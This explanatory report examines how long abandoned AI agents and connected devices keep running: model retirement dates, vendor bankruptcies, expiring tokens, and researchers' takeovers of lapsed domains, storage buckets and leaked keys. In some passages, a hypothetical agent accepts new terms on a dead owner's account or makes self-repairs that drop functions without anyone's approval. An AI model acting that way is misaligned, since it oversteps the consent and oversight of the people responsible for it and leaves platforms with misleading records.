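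Reddit's charges can't explain the whole decline, because the number of active bots had been falling since early 2022. The sample over-represents helpful, long-lived bots, since each needed at least ten votes from users who had recognised it as a bot to be included. AutoModerator, which Reddit itself runs, was unaffected and now produces roughly ten times as much activity as the other bots combined.

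X changed its prices again in 2026, but this time a bot could keep running for a while even if its maker did nothing. In February, X moved active users of its free plan to pay-per-use and gave them a one-time $10 voucher (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). By then the cheapest flat-rate plan had risen to $200 a month (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). On 1 June, X automatically moved that plan's subscribers to pay-per-use as well, except for those who opted out, who lost access (maxrave.dev, *X is moving legacy Basic API plans to pay-per-use*).

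OpenTweet's *Is the X API free in 2026?* (2026) lists prices of about 1.5 cents for an ordinary post and 20 cents for one with a link. At those prices, the $10 voucher would last a bot that posts hourly about four weeks, or two days if every post had a link. A bot that posted one link a week could keep posting for nearly a year.

Some bots had moved from Twitter to botsin.space, a Mastodon server for bots that opened in 2017. In late 2024 its owner closed it to new accounts and planned to make it read-only soon after 15 December (downes.ca's *RIP botsin.space*). A bot that moved there in April 2023 had about 20 months before somebody had to move it again.

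### How long a model lasts

Model providers routinely retire models. After a model's retirement date, calls to it fail, and an agent configured to use it can't generate output. The table gives the time from release to retirement for ten models.

| Model | Released | Retired, or due to retire | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 32 months |
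| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 4 March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 002) | 24 September 2024 | 24 September 2025 | 12 months |
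| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when companies stop supporting their software, and the Claude dates come from the same site's page on Anthropic. The Gemini 1.5 Pro dates come from Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, and the Gemini 2.0 Flash dates come from AI Tools History Archive.

A table of retirements exaggerates how much shorter the lives of OpenAI's newer models are than those of its older ones, because a model released in 2026 can appear in it only if OpenAI retired it quickly. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, isn't in the table because it has no retirement date yet. Anthropic has retired all six models it released between October 2024 and August 2025, so its record for that period doesn't have this problem. Those models lasted 12 to 16 months.

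Anthropic publishes only the earliest possible retirement date for models still in normal use. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its date in October 2026 and was still active in late November.

How long an abandoned agent keeps running depends on how old its model is when the operator disappears. Suppose the radio collector dies on 9 March 2027 and his payment card keeps working. If his agent is set to use GPT-5.1, OpenAI will stop processing its requests on 1 April, 23 days later. If it is set to use GPT-6 Luna, released in September 2026, and that model stays available as long as GPT-5, the agent can run until late January 2028.

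OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are using a model before they retire it, so the warning would go to the absent operator's inbox. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three months' for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, according to its *Model deprecations*.

### Fixed names and names that move

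Requests to a retired model fail, and at Google they typically return a 404 ("not found") error (Google Cloud). Make, an automation service, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow naming Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. For an agent with a fixed model name, model retirement is one of the few causes of failure whose date outsiders could know in advance.

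An alias is a name that stands for another model name. If the provider points it at each new model, an unattended agent that uses the alias switches to the new model without any change to its settings. But a short name may refer to only one version. The name gpt-5 refers to a single dated version, as a reply in the forum thread *Clarification needed* explains about OpenAI's short names, and OpenAI is retiring both on the same day. OpenAI has also set an end date of 1 December 2026 for chatgpt-image-latest, even though its name includes "latest".

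Sometimes the company that hosts a model switches users to a newer one automatically. Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades for standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before that version retired, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. Google announced "automatic routing" for one of its Gemini models on 1 December 2026 (Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*). An abandoned agent on such a service could run on several generations of models in turn.

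If an unattended bot's model were replaced, the bot wouldn't behave the same way afterwards. In their tests of ageing agents, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 of 50 and compared each agent with one that kept its old model. In an agent whose memory system repeatedly rewrites its own notes, moving from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the newer Haiku 5.5 lowered retention of stored facts by 64 percentage points by the end. With another memory system, replacing GPT-4o mini improved retention by 21 points. Retention changed by at most three points with systems that store past conversations or extracted facts and search them.

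The collector's agent could therefore still run after an upgrade but no longer identify the valves he wanted. The new model might also cost more. It might reject a setting the old one accepted, since the current version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations* covers API parameters as well as models.

When a fixed model name stops working, the rest of the agent usually keeps running. The heartbeat still wakes the software every half hour, the call to the model fails, and the hosting company still charges for the server. Anthropic hopes to make its past models available again at some point. If it did so under the old names, an agent whose calls had failed for two years might start writing to sellers again.

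### Models on the owner's own machine

Nobody can retire a model that the owner has downloaded. The site endoflife.date lists no end date for OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models. An agent that runs one of them on a computer in the collector's workshop needs that computer to keep working, and it needs electricity and an internet connection, which his household may keep paying for. It doesn't need a model provider, an API key or a payment card for its model calls.

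An agent running on a downloaded model would keep the same knowledge of the world while auction sites and prices changed. A downloadable model can still become unavailable if the owner rents it from a hosting company, because the company can drop it when too few customers use it. A retirement announcement would not affect the exposed machines that SentinelLABS found running Ollama.

### Interfaces, certificates, tokens and links

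Agents also depend on services other than the model, and these can change too. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents, to close on 30 November 2026, along with a feature that stored reusable prompts on its servers. An agent that fetched its instructions from those servers would lose them even if its model was still available. Similarly, when Twitter moved to version 2 of its API, old scripts needed new code to reach the new addresses, as CogDogBlog complained at the time.

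Websites prove their identity with certificates that expire. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a new certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Many sites renew their certificates automatically, so shorter lifetimes alone won't stop an unattended site. But if the renewal script breaks, the site will start to fail within 47 days under the 2029 limit, rather than 13 months.

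The collector's agent needs a current list of the authorities that issue certificates, though it needs no certificate of its own because it only connects to other people's sites. When a widely used root certificate expired in September 2021, some devices that nobody had updated could no longer connect to many ordinary websites.

Expiring login tokens can end an agent's access long before any bill goes unpaid. Under Google's 2025 rules, the token that keeps an app connected to a Gmail account expired after six months without use, which wouldn't affect an agent that checked its mail every half hour. But if the owner had left the app in testing mode, as hobbyists sometimes do, the token lasted only seven days, and the agent would lose access to its email within a week of the owner's death.

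Web pages disappear more slowly. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38% of pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. At a constant rate, that is just under 5% a year. If pages disappear independently, an agent that needed ten of them would have a 62% chance of finding them all after one year and 9% after five. The auction sites that the collector's agent reads are probably more likely to last than a random page, but a redesign can break a script that expects the old layout even when the address stays the same.

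### Performance with nobody maintaining it

An agent that keeps all its connections can still get worse at its job. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) measured this over 11 months at a delivery company that used automated agents to message customers who had stopped using its app. For the first four months, marketing staff wrote new material and adjusted the strategy. For the next seven, the staff added nothing and the agents continued with the existing messages.

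The trial covered 8.8 million people, and a randomly chosen 10% received the company's ordinary messages instead. The table shows how much the agents outperformed those messages.

| Measure | With staff (4 months) | Without staff (7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which people opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any positive engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a purchase or similar action | +0.3% | +0.2% |

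On average, most of the benefit lasted after staff stopped being involved, except for the effect on purchases, which was by then too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage rose while staff were involved, held steady for about four months after they stopped, and declined towards the end of the trial.

No group kept its marketing staff for the full 11 months, so the trial can't show whether continued attention would have prevented the decline. People may have tired of the messages. Jeunen and colleagues also work for Aampe, the company that makes the system.

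These agents choose among ready-made greetings, offers and sending times without using a language model. They learn from how people respond, so they had current feedback on their success throughout the trial. The collector's agent gets no such feedback, because nobody tells it whether it found the right valve. Aampe's trial also left out most of the failures described above, since the company's engineers presumably kept the servers and connections working. The four-month plateau is therefore better evidence of how long an agent's strategy stays useful than of how long an unattended agent keeps running.

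Zhu and colleagues' tests suggest that an agent may not detect its own decline. When facts changed during a run, agents using one memory system gave an outdated version 87% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 85% with the much newer GPT-6 Luna. The stronger model helped only when the model itself did the work that was going wrong, as in another memory system, where it cut outdated answers from 43% to 9%.

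They also asked agents to do tasks that depended on a remembered fact, such as drafting an email to the user's gym. Agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of the failed replies, and an abandoned agent that asked would get no answer.

### What an agent could repair for itself

A capable agent might avoid many of these failures by fixing its own software, and some of the fixes are simple. OpenAI publishes model shutdown dates in a form that programs can read, and offers a tool that lets Codex, its coding agent, move a project to a replacement model. An agent with permission to edit its own settings could check the date weekly and change one line to switch models.

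An agent would have to switch to another model before its only one is retired, because afterwards it can't read the error message or work out what to do about it. The owner could avoid this by giving it keys for a second provider, or a short script that picks another model when a call fails. The script can run without a model, but somebody has to install it before the failure.

| Failure | What the repair takes | Could an agent do it without a person? |
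|---|---|---|
| A retired model | A new model name | Yes, before the date or with a second model |
| A changed interface | New code | Yes, if it can edit its own software |
| A vanished web page | Another source | Often |
| An expired login token | A new login | Only with the password and any second factor |
| New terms or a new tier | The account holder's agreement | It could click the button, but not give the owner's consent |
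| A failed payment card | Money | Only if it has its own |
| An identity check | A document, a face or a phone number | Not honestly |

Qu and colleagues warned about faulty self-modifications, but a successful repair can also leave an agent doing less than before. Techrights' owners fixed their bot by removing its connection to Twitter, so it worked again but no longer did part of its job. An agent repairing itself might make the same trade-off without anyone's approval.

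The failures in the lower half of the table are harder for a bot to overcome because they occur at steps that companies often design to confirm that a responsible person is present. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, argued in February 2023 that charging about $100 a month "with ID verification" would clear out abusive bots (Social Media Today). In 2026, OpenLife's agents could write code but got stuck at phone checks and payment processing.

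Whether an agent keeps running through such a change depends largely on the access its owner left it. Suppose the collector had died in March 2023, leaving a present-day agent with the password to his Twitter developer account and access to the inbox that received the suspension notice. The agent could have signed up for the Free tier, selected itself as the app to keep and rewritten its code for version 2 of the API. Twitter's records would then have shown a new agreement and recent activity on the account, even though the customer had been dead for weeks.

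## Case reports of connected products whose maker closed

A company that changes its online service's terms or retires a model is still there to warn users, but one that closes may not warn them. Closures have already affected smart-home hubs, cars and robots that depend on their maker's server. The server runs only while somebody pays for it, and when the maker runs out of money, a buyer or whoever handles the insolvency decides whether to keep it running.

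The radio collector deals directly with large companies that are unlikely to close suddenly. If he had instead paid a startup for a ready-made collecting assistant, the startup would have rented the server and bought the model calls. The agent could then have stopped because the startup hadn't paid its suppliers, even though he was still paying the startup.

### Insteon's hubs stop, then start again

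Insteon, an American company, sold switches, sensors and hubs for smart homes. On Friday 15 April 2022, customers started reporting that the app was down and that their hubs couldn't reach the company's cloud, according to Stacey on IoT. By then, none of Insteon's managers still listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. Insteon didn't contact customers until the following Thursday, when it emailed them that it was dissolving and would sell its assets to pay creditors. *Insteon shuts down leaving smart home users stranded* (Rogerson, 2022) reports that the company had expected to sell the business in March, but the deal fell through.

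After Insteon closed, its devices could still communicate with one another inside the house. But automations didn't run and owners couldn't configure their hubs, according to Home Assistant (2022), which makes free home-automation software. Home Assistant offered this software as a replacement, since it runs on a computer in the home and can control Insteon's hubs without the cloud. Somebody in each household had to install it, so it couldn't help a house that nobody was looking after.

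By early June, a small group of Insteon customers had bought the company. They got the servers running again before they had access to the company's website, email service or social media accounts, so they had no official way to announce it. Many owners found out when their hubs came back online. Abandoned hubs could have come back too, because the repair was made on the company's servers.

An agent installed on a customer's machine could start working again in the same way if it kept trying to reach a failed vendor's server. It might also connect to a server run by a stranger who had registered the vendor's lapsed domain.

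### Fisker's cars and the price of a server

The electric-car maker Fisker did find a buyer while its servers were running, but the buyer mainly needed them for its own cars.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Fisker files for bankruptcy, and soon asks to sell more than 3,000 unsold cars to the leasing company American Lease for about $14,000 each |
| 16 July | The court approves the sale, which covers cloud access only for American Lease's cars |
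| Early October | Fisker states that it can't move the cars' data to another server, and American Lease files an emergency objection |
| 11 October | The judge approves Fisker's liquidation; American Lease agrees to pay extra to keep the cloud running |
| Later | Private owners lose their connection |

Silicon UK's *Fisker Unable To Migrate EV Data To New Owner's Server* reported the June and early October events, and the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the July terms. Dnistran (2024) described the October agreement as good news for private owners, whose association also gained access to the car's core software.

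The agreement broke down because American Lease wanted the owners' association to pay 58% of the running costs, which the association couldn't afford, according to EV Magazine's *When the Server Goes Dark*. AutoSpies reports that the cut-off also blocked a software recall, so owners lost a repair as well as the remote features. EV Magazine describes an effort by owners to build open-source replacements.

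A buyer might keep a failed agent startup's servers running for a few valuable customers in the same way. Other customers' agents would keep running too if they were too much trouble to separate, but they could stop once the buyer asked everyone to share the cost. A customer who had died, for example, couldn't agree to a new fee, even if their old card still worked. *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee* (Rojas, 2026) describes a hub whose free features came to cost $117 per year after its maker went bankrupt.

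### Moxie and the update that owners needed first

Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, used a language model in the cloud to hold conversations. In late 2024 its maker, Embodied, ran short of money and announced that the robot would soon go offline, four years after its release. Popular Science expected the shutdown within days (*‘I love you… goodbye’*).

Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, then announced that former engineers were working on OpenMoxie, a program that would let families run a replacement server on their own computers, according to *What Happens When Robots Die?*. When the program was ready, Embodied sent customers step-by-step instructions in a letter, *OpenMoxie Release*. Embodied warned them that its servers would stop by 30 January 2025 and that each robot needed the latest software update before then.

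The servers closed on 30 January. After that, a robot that had missed the update, for example because it had spent the winter in a cupboard, couldn't switch to OpenMoxie. Even an updated robot needed a person to set up the new server, so releasing the code helped families who were paying attention but would not help an agent whose owner had died.

### What a bankruptcy court does with a running service

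Insteon's customers lost service before they learned of any plan. An American company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy can instead keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Character.ai, a site where people chat with AI characters, did this in October 2026. Its characters aren't agents in the sense used here, because they reply to people and don't act on their own, but the case shows what can happen to an AI company's customers during an insolvency.

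According to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company kept the platform running and continued to bill subscribers after it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, so a subscriber who had died would still have been charged. The company planned to wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer.

On 4 November, the court approved rules for an auction. The company wanted to sell all or nearly all its assets free of creditors' claims and said it would separately notify suppliers whose contracts might pass to a buyer, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such contracts can include cloud hosting.

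Customer data caused more argument than the servers did. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract included none of them. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that by the end of November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop a sale that included those chats. One $10 million bid came from a company formed the day before, and the deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

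Another bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won with an offer of more than $32 million. Under the deal announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chats without interruption, but under-18s' accounts would not transfer. Character.ai expected to complete the sale around 31 December, 80 days after the bankruptcy filing, if the court approved it.

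Users could delete their accounts or export their data before the transfer, but the accounts of those who did nothing would go to the buyer with the platform. If an agent startup were sold on the same terms, a dead customer's agent could move to a new host without anyone having chosen that host.

An American company with no business left to sell usually goes into Chapter 7, in which a court-appointed trustee sells whatever has value. The trustee can keep a cloud contract, transfer it to a buyer or reject it. If the trustee does nothing for 60 days, the law treats most such contracts as rejected, unless the court allows longer. While the case is open, a supplier generally can't end a contract because the customer is bankrupt, even if the contract allows it, so AWS might not be able to rely on its right to suspend a company in liquidation, though somebody still has to pay for the service.

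Trustees can also sell domains and customer data. If the company had promised customers not to pass on their personal data, a sale that broke the promise would need approval from the court, which would first have to appoint a privacy ombudsman. Trustees can return an asset to the company if it is worth less than it costs to keep, which bankruptcy law calls abandonment. By then, a server with a year's prepaid rent could belong to a company that has no staff.

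Many small companies close without filing for bankruptcy, so no trustee looks through their cloud accounts. If the founders of an agent startup walked away, its customers might not know anything was wrong until their agents stopped because the company hadn't paid its bills.

### How long makers promise support

A handful of cases can't show how often products keep working after their makers close. Journalists write about a closure when thousands of customers lose something at once. They have little reason to write about a thermostat that still works three years after its maker dissolved, and its owner may not know that the maker is gone. CE Pro's *Insteon Down* (2022) lists Revolv, Iris, Staples Connect and Wink among earlier failures in smart-home technology, but such a list leaves out the products that kept working.

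In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of connected devices that wasn't limited to failed products. They examined the web pages of 184 devices, and only 21 of the pages (11.4%) stated how long the device would receive software support or when support would end, according to Consumer Reports' *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*. The makers that did disclose this did so inconsistently, according to Inside Privacy.

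The study measured what makers told buyers, not how long support lasted. Even a clear promise of five years of support does little for buyers if the company fails after two. According to Mondaq, the FTC's staff concluded that keeping buyers uninformed could, depending on the facts, violate existing law on warranties or unfair business practices.

Other governments have written more specific rules. Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, generally requires at least five years of support, or less for products with a shorter expected life, and makers must state the end date at the time of purchase. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. In the United States, a bill introduced in Massachusetts in 2025 would require makers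 of connected devices to disclose how long support will last.

The EU law also requires a maker that is about to close to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. That rule would have covered a shutdown without notice like Insteon's, though a fine does little to deter a company with no money. The law applies to software that customers install but generally not to a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers, so a startup that hosts its agents that way could close without owing its customers a warning.

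### AI services that closed in 2026

Several companies that sell AI assistants, or tools for building and running agents, closed a service in 2026. The length of notice they gave is the best available guide to how long an abandoned agent would keep running after its vendor decided to close the service.

| Service | Announcement | What happened next | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, paid accounts | 16 July | Access ended on 14 September | 60 days |
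| Relay, free accounts | 16 July | Access ended on 15 August | 30 days |
| A tool for companies' AI agents | Early November | Its cloud was due to close | 16 days |
| Flowise | 29 July | Its developers were due to archive the code on 10 August | 12 days, but installed copies could keep running |

Relay used AI to automate office work, such as email tasks. The dates of its shutdown come from Inbox Zero's *Relay.app Is Shutting Down* (2026). Its chief executive and some of its staff moved to Google's Chrome team, according to the Ghanaian Times' *AI automation startup Relay shuts down, staff joins Google’s Chrome team* (2026). AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) reports that in one week CrowdStrike, Meta and OpenAI each bought an independent tool for watching, testing or running agents. One of the three tools then gave its users 16 days' notice.

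Existing workflows on Relay kept running during the wind-down, and paying customers had free access until the end. If a paying customer had died on the day of the notice and the bank had closed the card the next morning, the customer's workflows could still have run for 60 days before they stopped. *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024) describes a similar case, in which the German company Gigaset closed the servers for its smart-home devices in 2024 and the devices became useless. People were still offering them for sale on eBay.

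Closing a service doesn't necessarily end the access that customers gave it, such as permission to read a Gmail account. What happened to the stored access tokens would depend on how carefully the vendor, or a trustee, deleted the vendor's records.

Ollie, an AI assistant for families, planned to text customers instructions for exporting their data before it closed on 6 November, and to refund subscribers for unused months (Chen, 2026, *AI Assistant Shutdown Closes Ollie's $7.5M Family App*). *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a month later Mocha, Anything and Rocket, three startups whose tools let people build apps by describing them, were also closing, and that their customers had to move their apps to avoid disruption.

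Flowise is an open-source tool for building AI apps and automated workflows. Its developers said they would stop accepting changes on 29 July, mark its software packages as deprecated on 10 August and end their official involvement on 31 August. The code would stay public, and anyone could continue to develop it. The developers encouraged users to maintain their own copies.

If the radio collector had built his agent with Flowise on his rented server, none of those dates would have stopped it, and it would have kept contacting sellers in September much as it had in July. But a security flaw discovered in October would remain on his server even if volunteers published a fix, because he wouldn't be there to install it. The agent might run for years longer than a customer's workflow on Relay, and throughout that time an attacker who found the flaw might be able to use the agent's email and auction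 accounts.

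## Studies in which researchers took over abandoned domains, storage and accounts

A stranger can influence an abandoned agent without finding a flaw in its software. Programs find most of the things they use by name, such as a web domain, a storage address or an account on a code-hosting site. When the holder of a name stops paying for it or deletes the account, somebody else can often claim it. Software written years earlier still looks up the same name and accepts whatever the new holder sends, unless it has another way to check the source.

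Suppose the radio collector's agent looks up valve prices on a hobbyist's website, and the hobbyist lets the domain lapse. The agent gets errors until someone else registers the domain. After that, it reads whatever the new owner publishes there, and the new owner may not know the agent exists.

Several security researchers have taken over abandoned domains, storage or accounts and recorded what still contacted them. Their logs show programs requesting resources that disappeared months or years earlier. An audit of one company or a scan of the internet would usually miss these requests.

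### A $20 domain and 135,000 systems

WHOIS is a service for looking up who holds a domain. Each domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has its own server, and programs have no standard way to find the right one. Programmers therefore usually write the server addresses into their software, which works because the addresses rarely change. But the .mobi server moved to a new address, and its old domain expired in December 2023.

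watchTowr Labs' *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* describes what happened when the security company's researchers bought the old domain for $20 and put a server on it on 30 August 2024. More than 76,000 internet addresses sent it queries within hours. By 4 September it had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems. More than half of those systems had turned up almost immediately, so they had probably been trying the dead address frequently.

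Many of these systems clearly weren't abandoned. They included government mail servers and VirusTotal, a popular service for checking suspicious files. Some certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for a website's identity, were also using the old server to find the email address of a domain's owner. One of them, GlobalSign, offered watchTowr's address as a contact for microsoft.mobi. All these organisations had staff, but nobody had noticed that an address in their software was out of date. *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires* (Murphy, 2024) reports that Identity Digital, the operator of .mobi, had acquired it through a series of takeovers. That history may help explain why nobody renewed the old server's domain.

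### Control pages left by intruders

The same team then studied web shells, hidden pages that intruders leave on a website to control it later. Some developers had secretly programmed their web shells to report back to domains that had since expired. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how the researchers registered more than 40 of these expired domains for about $20 each. By January 2025 they had recorded at least 4,000 separate backdoors, according to The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025). One of the compromised sites belonged to the Federal High Court of Nigeria.

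These reports are weaker evidence of unattended programs than the total suggests. The most common web shell, which accounted for more than 3,900 compromised domains, triggered a report only when somebody's browser loaded the page. Each report therefore shows that the page was still on the server and had a visitor. Some visitors were active intruders, including one who seemed to be testing a modified copy on a private machine. But the websites' owners had left the pages in place, presumably because they didn't know about them.

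### Eight million requests for missing files

Amazon's S3 service stores files in named folders called buckets. Until recently, a customer who deleted a bucket always gave up its name, and another customer could take it. In November 2024, watchTowr's researchers began looking for deleted buckets that governments, large companies, technology firms and major open-source projects had once used. They registered about 150 of the names and logged every request to those buckets, without sending back any files.

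The abandoned storage buckets that watchTowr Labs took over received more than 8 million requests in two months, an average of about 53,000 per bucket, according to its report *8 Million Requests Later*. The project cost a little over $400, including logging. Requests came from government and military networks, banks, universities and what appeared to be the card-processing servers of a major payment company. Many were for software updates or programs to install. More than a million were for files that specify which components a build server should include in new software.

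Houseparty, a video-chat app that closed in 2021, is the closest of these cases to an abandoned agent. Copies of its Mac version were still checking for updates more than three years later, although the app no longer had a service to connect to or a company behind it. Requests for its files came from almost 3,000 internet addresses.

The researchers chose buckets with interesting names and well-known former owners, so their results can't show how often an abandoned bucket still gets requests. Also, an internet address doesn't always correspond to one machine, and some requests came from people clicking on old links.

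### What a request shows about persistence

Each automatic request came from a system that was still running after a resource it relied on had gone. These logs are therefore evidence of persistence, but the age of the missing resource can't be taken as the age of the program requesting it.

| What the system asked for | How long it had been out of use | What probably made the request |
|---|---|---|
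| The old .mobi directory server | Eight months since the domain expired, and longer since the server moved | Servers in regular use, with an old address in their software |
| Houseparty updates | More than three years since the app closed | Macs that people still used for other things |
| An installer for Emscripten, a programming tool | More than nine years since its makers removed the bucket from their instructions | Old scripts, or people following old links |
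| Settings for a company's VPN equipment | Unknown | New machines that started up with old instructions |

The last row matters most for interpreting the others. A VPN device created that morning in a company's cloud account could request a file that had vanished years earlier, because somebody had copied the old address into its instructions. An address can therefore stay in use for a decade even if no machine using it runs for more than a month.

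The system's owner may also be present but unaware. Schneier on Security's *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets* presumes that the projects didn't realise the buckets were gone. In one case, some requests for files came from employees of the VPN company that had apparently abandoned the bucket. watchTowr could identify them because their requests included company usernames. Most requests included only an internet address, which doesn't show whether anyone is looking after the machine.

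The logs also leave out every program that crashed when its file disappeared, because a stopped program sends no requests. The programs that do appear could run without the missing file. Houseparty could keep checking for updates without receiving any, just as the collector's agent can write to sellers without the hobbyist's price list. Only the things an agent can't run without belong in the calculation of its lifespan. The other things it uses can lapse one by one while it keeps running, and a stranger might claim any name that lapses.

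### Accounts that outlive a company

Dylan Ayrey, a co-founder of Truffle Security, tested what somebody could access by buying a failed startup's domain. The buyer could recreate former employees' email addresses. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey reports that signing in with Google under those addresses gave access to the employees' old accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and services holding tax documents and social security numbers. The buyer could not read the employees' old emails.

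Many companies that accept Google's sign-in recognise a user by email address and domain, which both stay the same when the domain changes hands. Google also supplies a user identifier that isn't based on the address. But an engineer at a large technology company told Ayrey that this identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, so relying on it would lock out hundreds of the company's legitimate users every week.

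Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains for sale that had belonged to failed startups. He estimated that buyers could use them to get into more than 10 million accounts, assuming ten employees per startup and ten services per employee. He tested only one domain, so the total is a rough guess.

Ayrey's test shows that accounts, which agents need, can stay open after the company that used them has gone. No program contacted the domain as part of the test. Suppose two founders walk away from a startup and leave an agent running on a prepaid server. Whoever buys their domain might be able to sign in as one of them through the normal login page and find the agent's settings. The buyer could then read the agent's messages, change its instructions or switch it off.

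Someone could take over the collector's agent in a similar way if its email address were on his own domain. The domain could lapse while the server was still running, for instance if he had paid for them with different cards. Whoever registered the domain next would receive sellers' replies and could reset the agent's passwords on the auction sites.

### How long leaked keys keep working

A stranger with a copy of an agent's key that still works can use the agent's accounts without claiming an abandoned domain or storage name. The security company GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers published by mistake, tests whether they work, and retests them in later years. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the credentials GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked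 a year later.

| Year GitGuardian found the key | Share still valid in the latest test |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

Owners who replace a leaked key seem to do so early. Almost a quarter of the keys from 2025 had already stopped working, but fewer than 9% of the surviving keys from 2022 stopped working during 2025. If that slower rate continued, more than half of the survivors would still work seven years later.

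These keys stayed valid even though GitGuardian has a free service that emails programmers when it finds a key in their public code. Some owners may have ignored the email, never seen it, or feared that changing the key would break something, as happens with unknown servers. GitGuardian, which sells tools for managing keys, can't test every kind, so the percentages apply only to the kinds it can check. They also don't show how many owners had gone.

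The academic paper *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found a similar pattern on public websites. It traced working credentials through nine snapshots of archived web pages, where they stayed exposed for 12 months on average and for up to 60. The number of active credentials fell by only 10% in the first month. An owner who removes a key from a page may have replaced it or may have left it working, so tracing archived pages measures how long keys were exposed more than how long they worked.

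*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined keys in the skills that agents install. After the leaks were disclosed, keys were removed from 107 code repositories but remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Only revoking a key makes every copy useless, and an absent operator can't do that.

Anyone who has an abandoned agent's key can use its accounts, and a thief could make it stop running sooner by spending its money. If a thief spent $5 a day with the collector's key, the $6.40 of model credit left when the bank closed the collector's card would last less than a day and a half instead of 32 days.

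### Hazy Hawk

Criminals also take over abandoned web addresses. Portal and Burton (2025), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*, describe a group or individual that their company, Infoblox, calls Hazy Hawk. Since at least December 2023, it has hijacked forgotten addresses belonging to dozens of organisations, including universities, government agencies and large accounting firms.

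In February 2025 Hazy Hawk gained control of an address at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. The CDC had stopped using a site on Microsoft's Azure cloud but had kept a record directing visitors there. Hazy Hawk took the site's name and put up pages offering pornography and a football match. Search engines ranked the pages well because they appeared under the CDC's domain, and visitors who clicked were sent to scams. The security journalist Brian Krebs spotted the pages and alerted Infoblox.

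The developer Jeff Tian had claimed another address six years earlier for a software tool. Hazy Hawk was using it by November 2024, but Tian didn't find out until January, when the people who run the parent domain told him that his page was showing sports news.

Portal and Burton think finding these addresses takes a lot of skill and access to specialised data, yet Hazy Hawk used them for ordinary advertising fraud. It targeted people, and Infoblox doesn't report any attempt to influence AI agents. But an agent that judged a page by its domain would have had good reason to trust one on the CDC's domain.

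### What providers have changed

Some fixes apply only to the names that researchers had already claimed. AWS took over almost all of watchTowr's buckets and blocked anyone from using them again. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, did the same for the web-shell domains. An American cybersecurity agency removed a link to one of the buckets from an advisory it published in 2012.

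Google asked the certificate industry body to stop its members from using WHOIS to confirm who owns a domain, and the method ended in July 2025. In March 2026 AWS began letting customers create buckets with names that only their own account can use. Old buckets keep their old names, so the change doesn't protect a program written in 2015. Portal and Burton note that some cloud companies, including Microsoft, have added protections against the reuse of abandoned names, although Hazy Hawk still took over the CDC's Azure site.

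Google closed Ayrey's report in October 2024 as something it wouldn't fix, then reopened it in December, ten days after a security conference had accepted his talk, and paid him $1,337. According to The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025), Google maintained that the existing user identifier already protects against the problem if other companies use it. Ayrey's post doesn't record a later fix.

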